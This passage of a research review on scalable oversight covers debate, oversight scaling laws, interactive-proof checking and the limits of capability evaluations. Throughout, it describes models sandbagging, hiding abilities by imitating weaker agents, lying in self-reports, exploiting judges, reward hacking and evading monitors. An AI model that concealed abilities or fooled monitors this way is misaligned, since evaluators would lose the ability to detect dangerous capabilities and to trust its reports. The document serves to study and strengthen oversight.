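All three studies fit the idea that debate helps when it gives the judge new information the judge can use. In the story experiments, this was a quotation. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, it was a specific objection the judge could test, such as an input on which the program would fail. Debates about the exam questions probably produced fewer objections the judge could test, because a judge who doesn't know the subject cannot easily tell a real mistake from an invented one.

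The rules also differed. The critic in the May study could agree with a correct answer, while in every July debate one of the two models had to defend a wrong answer. This may be why the July debates did worse than showing the judge both models' separate arguments. But assigned positions do not always prevent a gain, since the October debates also used them and still helped people.

None of the three studies trained models to win debates, so they show how much a weak judge can learn from strong models that mostly follow instructions, but not whether competition would make a dishonest model reveal what it knows. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) need evidence that it would, because the safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on debate as a trustworthy training signal. According to Carro and colleagues, one recent attempt to train debaters with a weaker judge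 improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

### As the gap widens

Debate may work best when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was far weaker and when it was the same model as the debaters. The October results for models are similar, since debate helped GPT-5.2 and hurt the much smaller Gemma. But debate also helped people, who were presumably far weaker than the debaters.

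In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how a weaker overseer's success depends on the gap in ability between it and the stronger system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between the two and rated general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind an opponent would expect to score about 9%. With a 400-point gap in general ability, overseers succeeded in 51.7% of debates, 13.5% of games of Mafia (in which players try to identify hidden liars), 10.0% of searches for backdoors in code, and 9.4% of war games. All of these rates fell as the overseen system became stronger.

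The same researchers also considered chains of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each step more reliable, but every step has to work. If two independent steps each succeeded 51.7% of the time, both would succeed only 27% of the time.

### Questioning a single model

An overseer without a second model can still question the first one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which questioning limits the chance of accepting a false claim, however clever or dishonest the model is. It adapts the *interactive proof*, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, to allow for a human verifier who makes mistakes.

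Suppose that a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c. The claim then passes the check with probability at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/r after each passed check. They reject the claim if a check fails and accept it if the score reaches 1/δ. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model bases its answers on earlier questions. As in the earlier test of two forecasters, this holds because the expected score for a false claim never rises above 1.

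This works well if a single check is likely to expose a false claim. In the paper's example, a person has to check the product of two matrices and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and a 10% chance of rejecting a correct one. Freivalds' check multiplies the matrices by a random vector, which takes much less work than recomputing the product and exposes a wrong one at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about human error, five such checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong product below 3.3% and the risk of rejecting a correct one below 8.9%. Recomputing the product with the same total effort guarantees only a 6.2% limit on the risk of accepting a wrong one, because one long calculation gives more opportunity for mistakes.

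Random checks are much less useful when a claim fails in just one place. Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements to find conflicts in a conference schedule. If only one of 50 requirements fails, each check has a 1/50 chance of finding it. Even an organiser who never made mistakes would need 149 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to 5%, whereas checking all 50 in order would settle the question. If the organiser got 1% of checks wrong, the method would need 150 checks and could guarantee only about a 22% chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule. An honest debater who had found the conflict could point to it immediately.

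The guarantee also requires the overseer to have the original records and a complete list of requirements, neither of which the model can change. If the model writes the list or supplies the only copy of the records, a false claim may pass every check. The overseer must also know q and c in advance. Their values are easiest to justify for tasks such as schedules and matrix products, and much harder to justify for a research plan, where nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong.

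## Tests for abilities the evaluator cannot perceive

Developers test models before release to find out whether they have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A model that succeeds has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) studies a further limit, which is that a test can reveal only the differences in a model's behaviour that the evaluator can perceive.

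### Sorting inputs into groups

Mahran describes every agent, whether evaluator or examinee, by grouping together the inputs that the agent cannot tell apart. The main assumption is that an agent gives the same reply to every input in a group. One grouping is *at least as fine* as another if each of its groups lies within a single group of the other. These groupings are the noiseless information structures described earlier, and a coarser one is a garbling of a finer one.

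A smaller version of an example in the paper has four inputs, each a worked solution to a mathematics problem. The reasoning is valid or flawed, and the final answer is 3 or 8. The evaluator's rubric covers only the final answer, so the evaluator sorts the solutions into two groups, one for each answer.

In the *echo test*, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. This evaluator accepts any solution with the same final answer. The table shows how three examinees might reply.

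| Examinee | Reply to valid 3 | Reply to flawed 3 | Reply to valid 8 | Reply to flawed 8 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads reasoning and answer | Valid 3 | Valid 3 | Valid 8 | Valid 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Reads only the answer | Valid 3 | Valid 3 | Valid 8 | Valid 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Reads only the reasoning | Valid 3 | Flawed 3 | Valid 3 | Flawed 3 | 2 of 4 |

The first two examinees behave identically, although only one can spot flawed reasoning. The third cannot tell a 3 from an 8, so it gives the same reply to two solutions with different answers and fails on one of them. Its grouping is neither finer nor coarser than the evaluator's, because each agent makes a distinction that the other misses. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents built in different ways.

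### Why one examinee can hide and another cannot

An evaluator can *grade* a test if inputs that look the same to it always have the same acceptable replies. The first theorem is that an examinee whose grouping is at least as fine as the evaluator's can pass every such test, provided each input has an acceptable reply. Each of the examinee's groups lies within a single group of the evaluator's, so the examinee can tell which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to. All inputs in that group have the same acceptable replies, so the examinee can pass by giving any of those replies.

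The examinee can also use this method to look less discerning than it is. It works out what a coarser agent would perceive and replies as that agent would. Its behaviour then matches the coarser agent's on every input, so no series of questions can distinguish the two. The easy direction of Blackwell's theorem uses the same copying argument.

The second theorem concerns an examinee that confuses two inputs that share no acceptable reply. The examinee gives both inputs the same reply, so it must fail on at least one. In the echo test, two inputs that the evaluator can tell apart never share an acceptable reply, because that reply would have to look like both. An examinee that confuses such a pair will therefore have failed by the time the evaluator has tried both.

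As long as each of the evaluator's groups contains a possible reply, an examinee can pass the whole echo test if and only if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can. Such an examinee could also pass every other test the evaluator can grade, so no other gradable test can show more than the echo test about which inputs the examinee can tell apart.

### A floor without a ceiling

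Passing the echo test on every input shows that the examinee distinguishes at least as much as the evaluator does. It doesn't set an upper limit on what the examinee can distinguish, because an examinee that distinguishes much more can give the same replies.

Telling inputs apart is necessary for an ability but does not guarantee it. If a model cannot tell apart two questions with different right answers, it gets at least one wrong. But a program that only repeats its input passes the echo test without being able to do anything else.

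When evaluators doubt a poor result, they often reword the questions, give the model better tools or try harder problems. These changes can help a model that is trying to succeed, but they do not change what the evaluator perceives. In the example, the evaluator could keep sending solutions without ever learning whether the first examinee reads the reasoning, because the rubric ignores it.

If the rubric also covered the reasoning, a willing examinee could prove that it reads the reasoning. An unwilling one could keep replying with valid solutions, and would fail on the flawed ones exactly as the second examinee does. A more discerning evaluator therefore lets a willing model demonstrate a higher minimum level of ability, but still cannot tell perfect concealment from weakness.

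How much an AI judge can distinguish also depends on its instructions. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that telling judges to ignore cues such as citation formatting can reduce bias but also make them worse at distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

Evaluators cannot tell from a pass whether their rubric was too coarse and missed something important. They also cannot rely on the model's own account of what it can distinguish. If a model falsely claims to distinguish two inputs, an evaluator who can tell them apart can expose the claim, but if it falsely claims to confuse them, no test of its behaviour can disprove it.

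### When another monitor helps

Several observers together can distinguish two inputs if any one of them can. Mahran concludes that adding a monitor lets them distinguish more only if it separates some pair that all the others confuse. In the example, adding a monitor that reads only the reasoning lets the two monitors together divide the four solutions into four groups, although each alone divides them into only two. Adding a second monitor that reads only the answer provides no new distinctions. Asking the same judge repeatedly can average out random mistakes, but it cannot reveal a difference that the judge never perceives.

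The same reasoning applies when a model controls one of the evaluator's sources. Suppose a coding model writes an account of its work, while a log that it cannot alter records which files it changed. If only the account explains why the model changed a file, the model can lie about its reasons, but it cannot deny changing the file without contradicting the log. In general, the model can misrepresent only what none of the other sources would reveal. This holds only if the evaluator compares the sources and the model's actions do not affect the other sources. Asking the model for a longer explanation provides no independent evidence, because the model controls that too.

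### Honest weakness mistaken for concealment

In the echo test, an examinee that hides its ability by imitating the evaluator's own level passes every item. A detector that treats failures on easy items as a sign of concealment would therefore miss this examinee and instead flag one that honestly confuses a pair.

Real concealment is less exact, so such a detector may catch some cases and seem to work. Suppose 10 of 100 models are concealing abilities, and the detector flags 6 of them along with all 90 honestly weak models. Its success rate would be 60% if it were tested only on the concealing models. But only 6 of its 96 flags, about 6%, would be correct, so a flagged model is less likely to be concealing abilities than a model picked at random, for which the chance is 10%. Mahran recommends that any test of such a detector include honestly weak models that appear about as capable as the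 concealing ones.

### Which assumptions matter

The theorems assume that a model always gives the same reply to the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an evaluator may be unable to fix the random seed. An examinee that confuses two inputs could then pass both by luck. If its reply suits the first input with probability p, it suits the second with probability at most 1 − p, so the chance of passing both is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. If the evaluator tries each input m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 4⁻ᵐ, or less than 1 in 1,000 with five tries each. With this kind of randomness, the floor therefore holds with high probability but not with certainty. Mahran leaves open the case of an agent that confuses two inputs only some of the time.

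The theorems also assume that the examinee has no memory, since memory would weaken this bound. If the third examinee expects one solution with each answer, it can reply 3 the first time and 8 the second. It then passes both items half the time, even if the evaluator chooses the order at random. An evaluator can prevent this by tossing a coin to choose each item's answer, so that the examinee's chance of passing all the items halves with each one added.

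Another assumption is that the examinee knows how its evaluator perceives inputs. An examinee that guesses wrong may reveal that it is hiding an ability, but only to an evaluator who knows how a weak examinee replies when it hides nothing. The evaluator needs this knowledge because any pattern of replies could have come from an agent that conceals nothing.

Mahran discusses a 2025 study by Li, Phuong and Siegel that gives some idea of how much partial knowledge of a monitor helps models evade it. Among models that had successfully underperformed on a test, the monitor failed to catch 2–6% of attempts when the models did not know about it, and 16–36% when they knew that it would read their output but not what it would check.

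The assumption of free computation matters most for interpreting the first theorem, which shows that a suitable set of replies exists but not that the examinee can find them. For example, anyone who can multiply can grade a test that asks for the factors of large numbers. A model may read every digit correctly and still be unable to factor the numbers, so a model that succeeds has shown an ability the evaluator may lack. The theorem therefore does not limit an evaluator to certifying abilities it has itself.

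Mahran's definition of perception also limits what we can learn about language models from the second theorem. Copying counts as perception, so a model that can repeat any prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt, however little it understands. Its wrong answers therefore come from a lack of competence, which the theorem does not cover. The first theorem still applies, because a model that can produce a weaker model's replies can pass for the weaker model.

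### Looking inside the model or changing it

Probes of a model's internal activity can reveal distinctions that its answers do not. But if a probe gives the same reading for two inputs, the model may still distinguish them, because the probe may discard the relevant information. Failing to find a distinction therefore proves that it is absent only if the probe discards no information.

An evaluator who can alter the model has more options, because the theorem about imitation applies only to unaltered models. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. In one set of tests, this significantly raised the scores of deliberately underperforming models in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas models already performing at full ability got worse. Tice and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found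 that training on a few good demonstrations often recovered abilities that models had hidden.

Training can also make failures more informative. Mahran calls an examinee *cooperative* if it passes the echo test whenever its grouping allows. When a cooperative examinee fails, it confuses some pair of inputs that the evaluator can tell apart. Training a model on correct answers may make it more cooperative, provided it does not also hold back during training. If the model then passes, it may have learned the ability from the training, and the evaluator may overestimate what it could do before. For an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities, overestimating them is safer than missing them.

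### How many true labels a weak judge can save

So far the evaluator has been the only source of verdicts. An overseer may also be able to get correct labels, for example from experts, but only for a few answers because of the cost. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how much an AI judge's cheaper verdicts can reduce the number of such labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy.

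The overseer can correct a biased judge by averaging its verdicts over many answers, then adding the average difference between the expert labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled answers. A refined version gives the judge more weight the more closely its verdicts track the truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using only the labels and verdicts is more precise. They also prove that if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, using the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

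This is because a judge that is no more accurate than the model never gives the overseer good grounds to think that an answer is wrong. Let b be the model's accuracy and r the probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict. If r were below 1/2 after an unfavourable verdict, following the judge would be more accurate than assuming that every answer is right. But that assumption is correct with probability b, and the judge's accuracy is at most b. So r is at least 1/2 after either verdict.

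The variance remaining after a verdict is r(1 − r), which is at least (1 − r)/2. Since r averages b, the average remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2. Before the verdict, the variance was b(1 − b), which is less than 1 − b. The judge's verdicts therefore remove less than half of the variance, however many there are, and only expert labels can reduce the rest.

The table applies the formula to a model that is right 90% of the time, with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

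| Judge | Accuracy of verdicts | Expert labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every wrong answer and one in nine right ones | 90% | 556 |
| Misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 90% | 610 |
| Answers yes-or-no questions itself, shares all the model's mistakes and makes as many again | 80% | 988 |

The judge in the last row is nearly useless because it approves all of the model's wrong answers. If used without expert labels, it would also rank better models lower, because it agrees with this model on 90% of questions but would agree with a perfect one on only 80%.

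Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in labels for several language models of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts always saved less than half.

The limit loosens as the judge improves. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many errors could save up to three-quarters of the labels. A judge may make far fewer errors than the model when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

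*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, the correction with the best weight is as precise as any method can be in large samples. Even the unweighted correction is more precise than the classical approach of estimating the judge's two error rates and inverting them.

With few labels, however, using the judge can be worse than ignoring it. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the overseer has to estimate the judge's weight from the same scarce labels. For normally distributed scores and n labels, the judge helps only if its correlation with the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 labels. The overseer therefore needs some reason to trust the judge before there are enough labels to measure its accuracy.

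An overseer can also save labels by choosing which answers to check, instead of picking them at random as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* assumes. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) does this to test whether an update has made a model worse. Wherever the old and new versions give the same answer, their scores are equal, so the overseer needs labels only where they disagree. A judge can suggest which disagreements to check first. A biased or hostile judge may waste labels, but the result is still valid as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection and the overseer decides whether to check it before seeing the label. This method measures the change between two versions, not how accurate either version is.

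### Safety cases that rest on a missing ability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. One common argument is that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Mahran concludes that if the evidence comes only from the model's behaviour, this argument requires assuming that the model cooperated with the tests.

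How much a failed test lowers the probability of a dangerous ability depends heavily on whether the model cooperates. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. A cooperative model with the ability would fail their tests 5% of the time, and a model without it would always fail. If the model is certain to cooperate, a failure lowers the probability that it has the ability to 1.2%. If there is a 30% chance that a model with the ability would deliberately fail, the probability falls only to 7.7%. Even a test of the same kind that never missed the ability in a cooperative model would lower it only to 7.0%.

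To reduce the remaining doubt, developers need evidence about whether the model is holding back. They can get some by training it on the task, examining its internal activity and checking records that it cannot alter. The safety case should state this evidence separately from the test scores, since a model that hides an ability perfectly gets the same scores as one that lacks it. Developers can also avoid relying on the ability's absence by showing that their safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model had it.
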